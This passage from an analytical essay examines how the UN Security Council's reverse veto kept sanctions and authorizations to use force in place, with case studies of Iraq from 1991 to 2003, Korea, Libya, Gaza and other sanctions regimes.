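Even where the Council allowed trade, a company selling civilian goods to Iraq usually needed the sanctions committee's approval. Any of the committee's fifteen members could block a contract or place it on "hold" while considering it. According to Herring, only the member that had placed a hold could lift it, which reproduced the reverse veto for each contract. Although elected members in theory had the same power as permanent ones, the United States placed about ten holds for every one by Britain, and other countries rarely placed any.

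In October 1999, 23.7 per cent of the contracts submitted in the current six-month phase were on hold. The share was 53.4 per cent for water and sanitation, 65.5 per cent for electricity, and 100 per cent for telecommunications. By 25 May 2001 the committee had 1,696 contracts on hold, worth $3.67 billion, or 17.4 per cent of the value of everything submitted to it.

Individual holds could look absurd. One covered sixteen heart and lung machines because computers ran them, and another stopped $5.7 million worth of ambulances because they carried vacuum flasks. The United States and Britain worried about dual use, meaning that a civilian item might also help to make weapons. Their suspicion was partly justified, because Iraq had hidden a biological programme for four years. About half of the contracts on hold in May 2001 were waiting for technical details or information about the end users,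 which Iraq and its suppliers could have provided faster. But the UN programme's director, Benon Sevan, told the Council in 1999 that the lack of one small part could stall a whole project, and a spokesman for the programme said in 2000 that its observers had reported no major diversion of humanitarian supplies.

Members did not need a strong justification for a hold because the contract stayed blocked by default. A member could keep a pump out of Iraq by doing nothing, and the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, could only appeal to it to hurry. In June 2001, the United States released 410 contracts worth $703.5 million at once to show goodwill, which suggests that many of these holds had not guarded against any very serious danger.

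Russia also threatened a veto to stop a change to the sanctions. In 2001 Britain and the United States proposed "smart sanctions", which would have let most civilian goods through and tightened controls on smuggling. Iraq, which earned a good deal from smuggled oil, objected strongly. Russia threatened to veto the draft that summer, its sponsors withdrew it, and the existing system stayed in place. The Council did not adopt a version until Resolution 1409 in May 2002. From then on, goods went through unless they contained items on a review list, so a sale usually went ahead if nobody acted.

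### Oil-for-food

Holds became so important because of oil-for-food, a programme that let Iraq sell oil and use the proceeds, under UN control, to buy civilian goods. The programme gave relief without lifting any of the sanctions. The export ban remained legally in force, with an exception that the Council renewed every few months.

The Council first offered such an arrangement in August 1991. Iraq could sell $1.6 billion worth of oil, about $73 per person, but the UN would control the money and deduct compensation and inspection costs. Iraq refused, calling the terms an infringement of its sovereignty. Britain and the United States cited the refusal as evidence that Saddam Hussein preferred his people to suffer. Herring thinks the terms made refusal very likely and gave the two governments a propaganda tool. Both readings may be right, and either way Iraqis went without the revenue for five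 years.

The Council made a better offer in Resolution 986 of April 1995, and Iraq, by then much poorer, accepted it in May 1996. Iraq could sell up to $2 billion of oil every 180 days. Fifty-three per cent of the revenue paid for goods that the Iraqi government distributed in central and southern Iraq, and 13 per cent paid for goods that the UN distributed in the Kurdish north. A fund for victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait took 30 per cent, and the rest covered administration and inspections. The first supplies arrived in 1997. The Council later raised the ceiling on sales to about $5.3 billion every 180 days, and removed it in December 1999.

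By the end of March 2001 Iraq had sold $38.6 billion worth of oil through the programme, but only $12.1 billion worth of goods had arrived. Herring puts the value of those goods at about $118 per person for each year of the programme. The compensation fund, holds and slow ordering all contributed to the gap. An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, found in 2005 that the Iraqi government had also collected about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges on oil and kickbacks from suppliers.

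Oil-for-food probably made the sanctions last longer. It eased the humanitarian pressure that might otherwise have forced a decision, and Herring sees sustaining the sanctions as one of its purposes. It also gave each side a reason to keep the programme, since Russian and French companies won many of the contracts and Britain and the United States could point to billions of dollars in relief. Without it, though, most of the same restrictions might have continued and Iraqis would have had less food, since even in 1999 no permanent member was proposing to lift the sanctions unconditionally.

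### How many children died

Nobody knows how many people died because of the sanctions, and the best-known estimate is probably wrong. In early 1999 the American public health researcher Richard Garfield estimated that at least about 100,000, and most likely about 227,000, more children under five had died between August 1991 and March 1998 than would have died at earlier rates. He attributed these deaths to the 1991 war and to failures inside Iraq as well as to the sanctions.

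A larger estimate soon replaced his. In August 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published surveys of child mortality that it had conducted with the Iraqi government in the centre and south, and with local authorities in the Kurdish north. In the centre and south, deaths of children under five had risen from 56 per thousand births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. Herring opened his article with that figure, and opponents of the sanctions repeated it for years.

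Supporters of the sanctions pointed to the north, where the same surveys showed child mortality falling. Peter Hain, a British foreign office minister, argued in 2000 that identical sanctions applied there and that the difference was Saddam Hussein. UNICEF rejected this explanation. It had measured deaths from 1994 to 1999, and oil-for-food had been running for too little of that time to explain the gap. The north also received more aid, and farming and evading the sanctions were easier there.

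Much of the gap they were arguing about may not have existed. Three large household surveys after Saddam Hussein's fall asked Iraqi women about the births and deaths of their children, and none found the large rise in child deaths that UNICEF had reported for the 1990s. The demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli compared the results in 2017 and concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the 1999 data to discredit the sanctions. The later surveys also cast doubt on Garfield's estimate, which he made before UNICEF published, using other studies carried out in Iraq under the same government.

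The sanctions still did great harm, and child mortality is only one measure of it. They cut off most of Iraq's income for six years and delayed repairs to water and power plants that the coalition had bombed. But the half-million figure should not be used to measure the harm done by the reverse veto. Most of the governments that argued over easing the sanctions had no way of knowing at the time that the figure was unreliable, because the most influential evidence about conditions in Iraq came partly from the Iraqi government, which wanted the sanctions lifted.

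### Resolution 1284 and the offer of suspension

After the air strikes of December 1998, the Council spent a year looking for a new policy. On 17 December 1999 it adopted Resolution 1284 by eleven votes to none, with France, Russia, China and Malaysia abstaining. The resolution replaced UNSCOM with a new inspection body, UNMOVIC, and offered to suspend the civilian sanctions before Iraq had fully disarmed. During a suspension, states could trade with Iraq again, but the sanctions would still legally exist. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*, which reprints the text, describes it as a compromise between governments that insisted on disarmament and those that wanted the sanctions ended.

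The process for obtaining relief was long. The inspectors first had to report that their monitoring system was fully working. For 120 days after that, Iraq had to cooperate "in all respects" and make progress on the remaining disarmament tasks. The Council also had to agree on financial controls. It expressed an "intention" to suspend the sanctions, for 120 days at a time, once these conditions were met. The Arms Control Association noted that the Council had left the meaning of "cooperated in all respects" for later discussion and had not yet said which disarmament tasks remained.

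France's ambassador, Alain Dejammet, said that the suspension could begin only through a new Council decision, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999). China wanted the suspension to start automatically if the inspectors reported well of Iraq. The American representative, Peter Burleigh, said that if Iraq fulfilled its key obligations, the Council "could decide whether" to suspend the sanctions. Ending a suspension would be much easier. If the head of either inspection agency reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the sanctions would return on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise, and any one permanent member could veto a decision to keep them suspended.

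Taken together with Resolution 687 and the committee's rules, this left Iraq with the following steps.

| Step | What it needed | What happened without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Easing the ban on imports into Iraq | A Council decision, open to veto | The ban continued |
| Freeing Iraqi exports | Council agreement that Iraq had completed the weapons terms, open to veto | The ban continued |
| Releasing a contract on hold | Consent of the member that placed the hold | The goods stayed out |
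| Starting a suspension | A Council decision, open to veto | The sanctions continued |
| Renewing a suspension after 120 days | A Council decision, open to veto | The sanctions returned |
| Keeping a suspension after a bad report from inspectors | A Council decision, open to veto | The sanctions returned |

At every step, disagreement among Council members kept the sanctions in force. The Council had set a time limit on the relief but not on the sanctions themselves. A few months later, with Iraq in mind, it began to put time limits on new sanctions against other countries.

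Defenders of the resolution had good answers to some of this. Peter van Walsum, the Dutch ambassador, who chaired the sanctions committee, objected to the complaint that Iraq could see no light at the end of the tunnel. He said that Resolution 687 had always set out how the sanctions could end, and that the Council was now offering to suspend them well before Iraq had fully complied. He complained that the new resolution's sponsors had made concession after concession without gaining a vote. Jeremy Greenstock, for Britain, said that a text designed to win Iraq's acceptance would have meant abandoning all the previous resolutions. Burleigh observed that no member, however it had voted, had claimed that Iraq had met its obligations.

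France, Russia and China each had a veto and thought Resolution 1284 inadequate, but they abstained and recorded their objections. The ordinary veto was of little use to a state that wanted relief from the sanctions, because blocking the resolution would have left the older, stricter rules in force, including the ceiling on oil sales that the resolution removed. Lavrov added that not blocking the text did not oblige Russia to go along with the use of force to implement it.

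Iraq rejected the resolution before the Council voted and kept inspectors out until November 2002, so it never tested whether the United States would have allowed a suspension. Meanwhile, the embargo was weakening as neighbours bought smuggled oil and, from 2000, some governments defied the ban on flights.

### Resolution 1483 and the lifting of the sanctions

The sanctions ended because the United States and Britain, the two states that had done most to keep them, invaded Iraq in March 2003 and removed its government. As occupying powers, they needed to sell Iraqi oil to pay for reconstruction, and the sanctions obstructed this, so they asked the Council to lift the embargo.

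For a few weeks, the reverse veto passed to Russia and France. Russia, which had argued for years that the sanctions should end, now said that the Council's resolutions required inspectors to certify Iraq's disarmament first. France suggested suspending the sanctions rather than ending them. Both had opposed the war, and both wanted the UN to have a larger part in running Iraq than Washington had proposed. They won concessions in return for letting the sanctions end. PBS NewsHour reported in *U.N. Lifts Sanctions on Iraq, Backs Coalition Control* (2003) that the American draft went through more than 90 changes in two weeks, including a stronger role for the UN in forming a new government.

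On 22 May 2003 the Council adopted Resolution 1483 by fourteen votes to none, with Syria absent. The resolution immediately ended all prohibitions on trade with Iraq except the arms ban. It gave the oil-for-food programme and the sanctions committee six months to close. It also reaffirmed Iraq's disarmament obligations and postponed a decision on the inspectors' future. The Acronym Institute's *End of the Sanctions Era* (2003) contains the resolution's full text.

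So the Council lifted the export ban without making the finding that paragraph 22 called for. No inspector had certified that Iraq was free of banned weapons, and none had done so by the time the Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007. John Negroponte, the American ambassador, gave the reason openly when he said that the liberation of Iraq had "cleared the path for today's actions" (U.S. Air Force, *United Nations lift sanctions against Iraq*). The sanctions ended once the condition that Gates and Major had announced in 1991 was met.

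### Veto or conduct

The American and British veto does not account for the whole delay. Iraq's conduct is enough to explain the export ban for at least eight of the twelve years between the ceasefire and the lifting. Iraq made its first false declaration in April 1991, before either government had threatened to keep the sanctions for as long as Saddam Hussein ruled, so the threats cannot have caused it to start lying. It refused long-term monitoring until November 1993 and hid the extent of its biological programme until August 1995. No honest member could have found paragraph 22 satisfied in those years. From December 1998 to November 2002, there were no inspectors in the country to report on Iraq's compliance.

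The remaining period, from late 1995 to 1998, is harder to judge. The nuclear work was essentially finished, inspectors were making progress elsewhere, and Washington was saying publicly that disarmament would not be enough to end the sanctions. If the Iraqi government believed Albright and Clinton, it had little to gain by giving up its last secrets. There is some evidence that prospects of relief affected its behaviour. It accepted monitoring a few months after the softening of 1993, recognised Kuwait's border after Russia had offered a timetable for relief, and ended all cooperation the day after the Council sent terms that did not promise to free its exports. The timing of these events is weak evidence, especially as threats of force also influenced Iraq, and its fear of Iran gave it a separate reason for secrecy.

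It is also unclear whether nine members would have voted to lift the sanctions even then, since nobody put a draft to the vote. When the Council threatened Iraqi officials with travel restrictions in October 1997, ten members voted in favour and five abstained, including France, Russia and China. Four abstained on Resolution 1284. Some of the members that voted with the Americans might have voted differently on a draft with a real chance of success, but lifting the sanctions would have needed at least four more votes than the critics ever gathered in public. The reverse veto remains a likely but untested obstacle to ending the export ban completely.

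The case is much stronger for the restrictions on civilian imports. Paragraph 21 let the Council reduce those restrictions at any time, without a finding on weapons. In March 1999, a Council panel recommended letting in food, medicine and basic farming and teaching equipment without committee approval. The members took nine months to agree because they were negotiating the change together with the new terms for inspections. Russia then held up a broader reform in 2001. The holds are an even clearer example, since each one let a single government keep goods out. Iraq bears most of the responsibility for how long the oil embargo lasted, but vetoes in the Council and its committee did more to keep pumps and generators out of the country.

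## Authorizations to use force that nobody could withdraw

The Council ends an authorization to use force by the same vote as an embargo, but an authorization can remain useful with much less support. An embargo needs the cooperation of almost every state, so it weakens as governments lose confidence in it, whereas an authorization stays useful as long as one state with a capable army wants to rely on it. That state will often be a permanent member, which can veto the withdrawal of its own permission to fight.

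### Resolution 678

On 29 November 1990 the Council adopted Resolution 678, the legal basis for the 1991 Gulf War, by twelve votes to two, with Cuba and Yemen against and China abstaining. The resolution authorized states cooperating with Kuwait's government to use "all necessary means", the Council's usual phrase for armed force, unless Iraq left Kuwait by 15 January 1991. They could use those means to enforce Resolution 660, which demanded the withdrawal, and "all subsequent relevant resolutions", and to restore "international peace and security in the area".

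The Council did not define the area or explain what would count as restoring peace there. It was also unclear whether the subsequent resolutions were only the ten it had adopted since Resolution 660 or included any it might adopt later. The American Society of International Law's *The Legal Background on the Use of Force* observes that the text, read literally, could cover any further force that might be needed for peace in the area. Fry, in *Remaining Valid*, a 2007 defence of the legality of the Iraq war, points out that the Council set no end date and gave the UN no means of controlling or even supervising the fighting.

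Malaysia voted for the resolution, but on 25 January 1991, eight days into the bombing, it complained that the coalition was treating the text as a "blank cheque". By then its two-year term on the Council had ended, so it could no longer vote on the matter.

### The Soviet plan of February 1991

On 22 February 1991, with a ground offensive about to start, the Soviet government announced a peace plan that Iraq had accepted. Under the plan, Iraq would begin leaving Kuwait the day after a ceasefire and finish within twenty-one days. The Council's other resolutions would then lapse, because the reasons for them would have gone. This would have ended the embargo, Iraq's liability for the damage it had done, and the coalition's permission to fight without a Council vote.

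The United States and Britain insisted on a Council vote, which either of them could veto. President George H. W. Bush gave Iraq until noon the next day to start withdrawing, and the ground offensive began on 24 February.

Caron used this exchange to illustrate the reverse veto, but he noted that many other Council members also opposed the Soviet plan, so a draft to adopt it would have failed even without a veto. The two governments claimed the power to keep the authorization in force against the wishes of the rest of the Council, but they did not need it in February 1991. If nine members had backed the plan, either government could have vetoed it, and the coalition could have kept fighting with the Council's legal authority even though most of the Council wanted the war to stop.

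### Whether the ceasefire ended the permission

The coalition stopped fighting on 28 February. On 2 March the Council adopted Resolution 686, which listed what Iraq had to do next, such as freeing prisoners and renouncing its claim to Kuwait. The Council recognized that the authorization to use force would "remain valid" during the period Iraq needed to comply. A month later, in Resolution 687, it set the terms of a formal ceasefire, including Iraq's disarmament. The Council affirmed its earlier resolutions "except as expressly changed below", but left open whether that authorization was still in force.

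American and British lawyers argued that the ceasefire had suspended the authorization without ending it, and that a serious Iraqi violation of the ceasefire terms, a "material breach", would bring the authorization back. This became known as the revival argument. Two State Department lawyers, Taft and Buchwald (2003), defended it in *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law*, partly from the ordinary meaning of a ceasefire, which one side need not observe if the other breaks it. They cited the 1907 Hague Regulations on land warfare, under which a serious violation of an armistice entitles the other party to denounce it.

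The events of January 1993 partly support them. The Council's president issued statements that month on Iraq's obstruction of UN flights and its incursions across the Kuwaiti border, and American, British and French aircraft then bombed Iraq. The Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said the raid had a mandate under Resolution 678. Taft and Buchwald note that France took part in the raid, although it later challenged the legality of the 2003 invasion.

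Two American lawyers, Lobel and Ratner (1999), gave the fullest reply in *Bypassing the Security Council*. They proposed that a permanent ceasefire should end an authorization unless the Council provides otherwise. A permanent ceasefire, as they used the term, is meant to end the war for good, even if the political quarrel continues for decades, and not just to pause it for a few days or weeks. They argued that a broken ceasefire does not by itself let the other side start fighting again. The contrary rule in the Hague Regulations dates from a time when states could lawfully go to war, but the UN Charter now forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Council's authority.

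The drafting history mostly supports them. The first American draft of Resolution 686 affirmed a right to "resume offensive combat operations" if Iraq failed to meet every demand, but negotiators dropped that wording. The first American draft of Resolution 687 would have let coalition states use all necessary means to guarantee the Kuwaiti border, and other members rejected that too. India and China abstained on Resolution 686 because it continued the authorization, but voted for Resolution 687, and India's ambassador told the Council that the border guarantee gave no country authority to act alone. The ceasefire took effect when Iraq accepted its terms, before Iraq had carried them out.

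Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, also objects to revival on the ground that the ceasefire agreement was between Iraq and the Council, so an Iraqi breach could not give the coalition states, which were not parties, back a right to use force. This also offers a way to explain the 1993 bombing. Lobel and Ratner stress that the Council, through its president, had found Iraq in material breach beforehand, and that Iraq had violated the Kuwaiti border as well as obstructing inspectors. In the crisis of early 1998, Britain and the United States repeatedly asked the Council to declare another material breach, and it refused. They bombed Iraq that December anyway. In its letter to the Council, the United States argued that the Council had reached such conclusions before and "need not state these conclusions on each occasion".

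Fry answers from the text of Resolution 686. He argues that the Council kept the authorization valid until Iraq met eight demands, that nothing in Resolution 687 expressly changed this condition, and that Iraq never met all eight. This is a careful reading, but it turns a clause about the period needed for compliance into a permission lasting twelve years. Fry finds it a mystery that the American and British governments did not rely on the clause in 2003.

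The rule that a permanent ceasefire ends an authorization resembles the theory of lapse that Britain used over Rhodesia, but the rule depends on an event that governments can easily check. It also removes the reverse veto, because states that want to resume the war need a new resolution, which their opponents can veto. Lobel and Ratner compared the problem to American emergency powers. President Truman declared a national emergency over Korea in 1950, and presidents used it for unrelated purposes for more than twenty-five years, until Congress passed a law to end such emergencies.

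The weakness in their case is that they were proposing a rule the Council had not adopted in 1991. States that preferred the revival argument could say they had voted for Resolution 687 on a different understanding.

### March 2003

The Council came closer to the American position in Resolution 1441, which it adopted unanimously in November 2002. The resolution declared Iraq in material breach, gave it a "final opportunity" to disarm, and warned of "serious consequences". If inspectors reported a further failure to comply, the Council would meet to "consider the situation". The resolution did not use the phrase "all necessary means", and the American and British ambassadors assured the other members that it contained no hidden trigger for war.

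Byers concludes that this was deliberate. After eight weeks of negotiation, each side had language it could use and knew that the other side did too. The British attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, based his published case for war on this language. He argued that Resolution 678 had authorized force, that Resolution 687 had only suspended that authority, and that a material breach revived it. Resolution 1441, he said, had found such a breach and given Iraq a last chance, which Iraq had plainly not taken. He added that the Council had promised to consider the matter and would have used the word "decide" if it had meant to require another vote.

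The argument depends on who could judge that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. On 24 February 2003 the United States and Britain introduced a draft resolution whose one operative paragraph stated that it had failed. White (2004), in *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq*, describes how Britain amended the draft to add a deadline and a list of tests, and how Russia and France still threatened to veto it. Several other members would probably also have voted against it. The sponsors never put it to a vote. On 17 March the British attorney general stated as fact that Iraq had failed to take the final opportunity, although his government had just been unable to get the Council to decide this.

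Taft and Buchwald argued that "the absence of Council action in no way diminished the effect" of the earlier authorization. If Resolution 678 was still in force, that follows, because an open-ended measure stays in force until the Council ends it. The Heritage Foundation's *U.N. Authorization for War with Iraq Is Unnecessary* argued similarly, noting that the Council had never rescinded Resolution 678. But the lack of a repeal is poor evidence of what the Council wanted, because either the United States or Britain could have vetoed one.

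The members who thought the authorization had ended could not get the Council to confirm this either. A resolution cancelling Resolution 678's permission to use force, or ruling on whether it still existed, would have been a substantive decision. The United States and Britain could therefore have vetoed it, just as France and Russia could have vetoed a new authorization. No court had jurisdiction to settle the question, so the states with troops on Iraq's border acted on their own interpretation.

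Unlike in February 1991, there is some evidence that nine members might have voted against the permanent members that wanted to keep the authorization. According to White, at a meeting on 19 March 2003, the day before the invasion, a majority of the Council criticised the coming war or warned that it would be illegal. White lists Angola, Chile, China, France, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan, Russia and Syria. Nine votes are the minimum needed to pass a resolution if nobody vetoes it. But criticising a war in a speech is easier than voting against the United States, and some of the nine might have abstained.

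None of them proposed repealing Resolution 678, and they had a good tactical reason not to. A proposal would have suggested that the resolution still authorized force, which they denied. If it had been vetoed, the American government could have claimed that the Council had considered ending the authorization and had not done so.

France may also have preferred to leave the question unsettled. Byers cites press reports that the French ambassador in Washington urged the White House in February to drop the second resolution and rely on the US interpretation of Resolution 1441. That would have spared France a public fight that it could not use to stop the war.

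A successful repeal might not have stopped the American invasion. The American Society of International Law's *Armed Force in Iraq* (2003) records that the United States, in its 20 March letter to the Council, relied on self-defence as well as the revived authorization. Britain relied only on the Council's resolutions, so without Resolution 678 its government would have had no public legal argument for taking part. White notes that British voters were then much readier to support a war that the Council had endorsed.

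### The UN Command in Korea

The Council permitted UN members to fight in Korea forty years before it adopted Resolution 678, and the command they fought under still exists. In June 1950, two days after North Korea invaded the South, the Council recommended that members help South Korea repel the attack and "restore international peace and security in the area", a phrase Resolution 678 repeats. In July it recommended that they place their troops under a single command led by the United States, and allowed the command to fly the UN flag. The Soviet Union could have vetoed either recommendation, but it was boycotting the Council over China's seat.

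The Soviet delegation returned in August. When the Americans wanted approval that autumn to carry the war into North Korea, they went to the General Assembly, because the Soviet Union would have vetoed a wider mandate in the Council. But the Soviet Union could not undo what the Council had recommended while its delegation was away, because the United States could veto any resolution to withdraw it.

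The UN Command signed the 1953 armistice, and no peace treaty has followed. Lobel and Ratner treat the armistice as their clearest example of a permanent ceasefire. They argue that if North Korea had flagrantly broken it in 1999, nobody would seriously have claimed a right to bomb the country under the 1950 resolutions. Consistent with this, when North Korean violations increased in 1967, the UN Command reported them to the UN and did not claim that the war had resumed. Fry replies that the Korean War may never technically have ended, but concedes that letting states revive such old permissions would cause serious instability. He accepts that authorizations generally lapse over time, but makes an exception for Iraq because of the words "remain valid".

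The command still exists even if the permission to fight has lapsed, and it is unclear whether the UN can dissolve it. In 1994 Boutros-Ghali told North Korea's foreign minister that the Council had only recommended the command's creation and had never controlled it. He concluded that no UN body was responsible for dissolving it and that the decision belonged to the United States. One can argue instead that the Council lent the command its flag and name, so it should be able to withdraw them. But that would take a resolution, which the United States could veto. On either view, the command continues until the American government agrees to end it.

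In November 1975 the General Assembly adopted two conflicting, non-binding resolutions on the command on the same day. In one, backed by Western states, the Assembly expressed the hope that the command would be dissolved once the parties had made other arrangements to keep the armistice. In the other, backed by North Korea's allies, it called for the command to be dissolved and the foreign troops under the UN flag to be withdrawn. The American government had offered that year to close the command in January 1976 if China and North Korea agreed that the armistice would stay in force, but it did not get that agreement. Closing the command posed a real difficulty because the command is a signatory of the armistice and helps to run it.

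### End dates and agreed endings

After the Gulf War, governments began to object to authorizations without limits. When the Council authorized an American-led force to restore Haiti's elected president in 1994, Mexico criticised the lack of a time frame and Brazil complained that the wording resembled Resolution 678. The Council put end dates on several other authorizations in the 1990s, but not all.

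| Authorization | Ending written into the text | If the Council adopts nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | None | No set end |
| Iraq, 1990 | None | No set end |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Two months | Permission ends |
| Haiti, 1994 | When the Council finds the country secure | Permission continues |
| Bosnia, 1995 | About one year | Permission ends |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Twelve months, then until the Council decides otherwise | Permission continues |
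| Libya, 2011 | None | Permission continues |
| Gaza, 2025 | 31 December 2027 | Permission ends |

Fry wrote that every authorization after Resolution 678 appeared to have an end date or an express termination. The Kosovo authorization is an exception. It set an initial period of twelve months and continues by default after that, so NATO's force there has never needed a renewal that Russia could veto. The same wording covers the UN's civilian administration of Kosovo, which Russia can now keep in place even if Western governments want it closed.

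Since 1996 the Council has had to renew its authorization for the peace force in Bosnia and its successors repeatedly. The end dates protect Russia and China from an indefinite Western force, and they also give any permanent member a regular chance to bargain. In 2021 Russia and China agreed to a renewal only after the sponsors removed references to the international High Representative, whom both wanted gone.

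The Council's authorization to use force in Libya had no end date and lasted until members agreed to end it. On 17 March 2011 the Council authorized states to protect Libyan civilians by all necessary measures and to enforce a no-fly zone. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. Russia and China soon complained that NATO was using the authorization to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. They could not withdraw it, because Britain, France and the United States were leading the campaign and each had a veto. Gaddafi died on 20 October. A week later the Council voted unanimously to end the authorization on 31 October, although Libya's new authorities had asked for more time.

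The vote was quick because the states that could have blocked it had got what they wanted. Nobody can know whether they would have agreed to end the authorization in July, when Gaddafi was still in Tripoli, but they gave no sign that they would. The experience in Libya made other authorizations harder to obtain. When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Syria that October, its ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya.

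The Council set an end date for its authorizations in Gaza. In Resolution 2803 of November 2025, adopted with Russia and China abstaining, it endorsed President Trump's peace plan. It authorized a Board of Peace, a new body chaired by Trump, to oversee Gaza's government, and an International Stabilization Force that may use "all necessary measures" to demilitarize the territory. Both authorizations expire on 31 December 2027 unless the Council renews them, so in early December 2026 they had almost thirteen months left.

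Before the vote, a former American official had urged a different approach in the Atlantic Council's *How a UN Security Council resolution could help end the war*, a "one-time-only" authorization modelled on the 1995 Bosnia resolution. But Bosnia is an odd model for a single vote, because the Council renewed its authorization of the military force there many times.

Just Security's *An Analysis of Resolution 2803 and the International Stabilization Force* correctly warns that the Council put no limit on renewals, so the board and the force could in theory stay indefinitely. But each renewal will need nine votes, and Russia and China will have to support it or abstain. The more immediate risk comes before the authorization expires. An analysis by the American Society of International Law (2025) finds that the Board of Peace is much less answerable to the Council than the UN administrations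 of Kosovo and East Timor were. If most members thought the force was abusing its mandate, they could end the authorization early only by a resolution that the United States could veto.

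## How often lifting was blocked, and what states did about it

The Iraq sanctions were not typical. The Council voted to lift most of the UN sanctions that have ended, usually with little argument by the time it voted. The United Nations (2023) counted 31 sanctions regimes from Southern Rhodesia onwards, each a set of sanctions with its own committee. That figure treats Somalia and Eritrea as one. The Council lifted the sanctions on Eritrea in 2018 but kept those on Somalia, so counting them separately is clearer and gives a total of 32.

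| What happened to the regime | Number | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| The Council voted to lift it | 12 | Southern Rhodesia, South Africa, Haiti (1994), Yugoslavia (twice), Angola, Libya (2003), Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Ivory Coast, Liberia (2016), Eritrea |
| The Council replaced it with another regime | 3 | Liberia (2001 and 2003), Iraq (2003) |
| It expired | 2 | Eritrea and Ethiopia (2001), Mali (2023) |
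| The Council lifted it in 2015 and it returned in 2025, though Russia and China deny this | 1 | Iran |
| It was still in force in late 2024 | 14 | Somalia, North Korea, Sudan and eleven others |

The first eighteen rows come from the United Nations list of ended sanctions committees. The last row is based on Ungar's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions*, an analysis for the International Crisis Group. Uppsala University's *Terminated sanctions* includes two sets of sanctions missing from the UN list: an oil embargo on the parts of Cambodia held by the Khmer Rouge, from 1992 to 1994, and diplomatic and travel sanctions on Sudan, from 1996 to 2001.

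The twelve votes to lift are weak evidence that lifting is easy, because some of them did not test the reverse veto. The Ivory Coast sanctions had only two days left to run when the Council ended them in 2016, so a veto would have achieved nothing. In other cases the dispute was already over. The Council lifted the arms embargo on South Africa a month after the country's first democratic election, and the sanctions on Angola's UNITA rebels within a year of the death of their leader, Jonas Savimbi. A permanent member has little reason to keep sanctions on a government it likes or a movement that has collapsed. Disputes over lifting are more likely when the leader who provoked the sanctions is still in power.

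The median ended regime lasted about nine years by Uppsala's dates, and twelve of the fourteen still in force in late 2024 were more than ten years old. But age alone is weak evidence of obstruction. The oldest regime, on Somalia, dates from 1992. Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee* (2026) reports that the Council unanimously renewed its panel of experts and the permission to inspect ships on 30 November 2026. The Council had also changed the regime a good deal by then. In 2023 it lifted the arms embargo on Somalia itself and imposed one on Al-Shabaab, the Islamist group fighting the Somali government. The Council dismantled Liberia's sanctions in stages, starting with timber in 2006 and finishing with arms in 2016.

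### Waiting for the permanent members to agree

The Council imposed sanctions on Eritrea in 2009 over its support for armed groups in Somalia and a border dispute with Djibouti. By 2017, UN investigators had reported for several years that they had no conclusive evidence of Eritrean support for Al-Shabaab, but the sanctions continued. Members that wanted to keep them could point to the unsettled border and to Eritrea's refusal to let the investigators in. Ethiopia made peace with Eritrea in July 2018 and asked for the sanctions to end, and the Council lifted them unanimously that November.

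Sudan's case looks more like a reverse veto. The Council had imposed sanctions to make Sudan hand over suspects in a 1995 attempt to kill Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in Ethiopia. By 2000 both Egypt and Ethiopia supported lifting the sanctions, but the United States wanted to wait. The Council lifted them on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, by fourteen votes to none, with the United States abstaining. By then the American government wanted Sudan's help against al-Qaeda. It seems likely that lifting the sanctions already had the necessary nine votes in 2000, though the 2001 vote does not prove it.

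A permanent member can also speed up the lifting of sanctions. In November 2025 the Council removed Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, and his interior minister from its list of people linked to Islamic State and al-Qaeda, as Global Issues' *Security Council lifts terror-related sanctions on Syrian President* (2025) reports. The United States, which was about to receive al-Sharaa at the White House, had proposed the resolution. Fourteen members voted for it and China abstained. The sanctions committee normally handles removals, and any member can object there. The sponsors instead took the matter to the full Council, where they needed only nine votes and no veto. The Council has also lifted its sanctions on al-Sharaa's former armed group, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN Security Council lifts sanctions on Syria's HTS*.

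China and Russia complain that Western members never intend to lift sanctions. In a March 2023 debate on Sudan, China told the Council that some members set benchmarks "too high to ever be met" (Security Council Report's *In Hindsight*, 2023). Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, made a similar charge in August 2026 about North Korea, Sudan, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. But the sanctions on all of these countries except North Korea now have end dates, so they lapse unless at least nine members vote to renew them. The Council renewed the South Sudan sanctions in 2026 by the minimum nine votes, with six abstentions (United Nations' *Security Council Renews Sanctions on South Sudan for One Year*, 2026).

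The North Korean sanctions have no end date, so a reverse veto could keep them in force. In October 2021 China circulated a draft to ease them. The draft never came to a vote, apparently because it lacked enough support, so the American veto power may not be what kept the sanctions in force.

In the few remaining cases, one or two permanent members probably delayed ending or easing a measure when nine members would have accepted the change. These cases include Sudan, the restrictions on Iraq's civilian imports, and Libya, which is the best documented.

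### Libya, 1992 to 2003

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, eleven of them on the ground. Nine months later another bomb destroyed a French airliner, UTA flight 772, over Niger, killing 170. American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyan intelligence officers with the Lockerbie bombing in November 1991, and French investigators also suspected Libyan officials in the UTA case.

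The United States and Britain demanded that Libya surrender the two men for trial, disclose what it knew, accept responsibility for its officials' actions and pay compensation. France wanted help with its judicial investigation. Libya refused to hand over its citizens, and in March 1992 the Council banned flights to and from Libya and arms sales to it. Ten members voted in favour and five abstained. In November 1993 the Council added a freeze on some Libyan funds and a ban on certain oil equipment, but still let Libya sell its oil. The sanctions had no end date. The Council reviewed them every 120 days, and they stayed in force when members disagreed.

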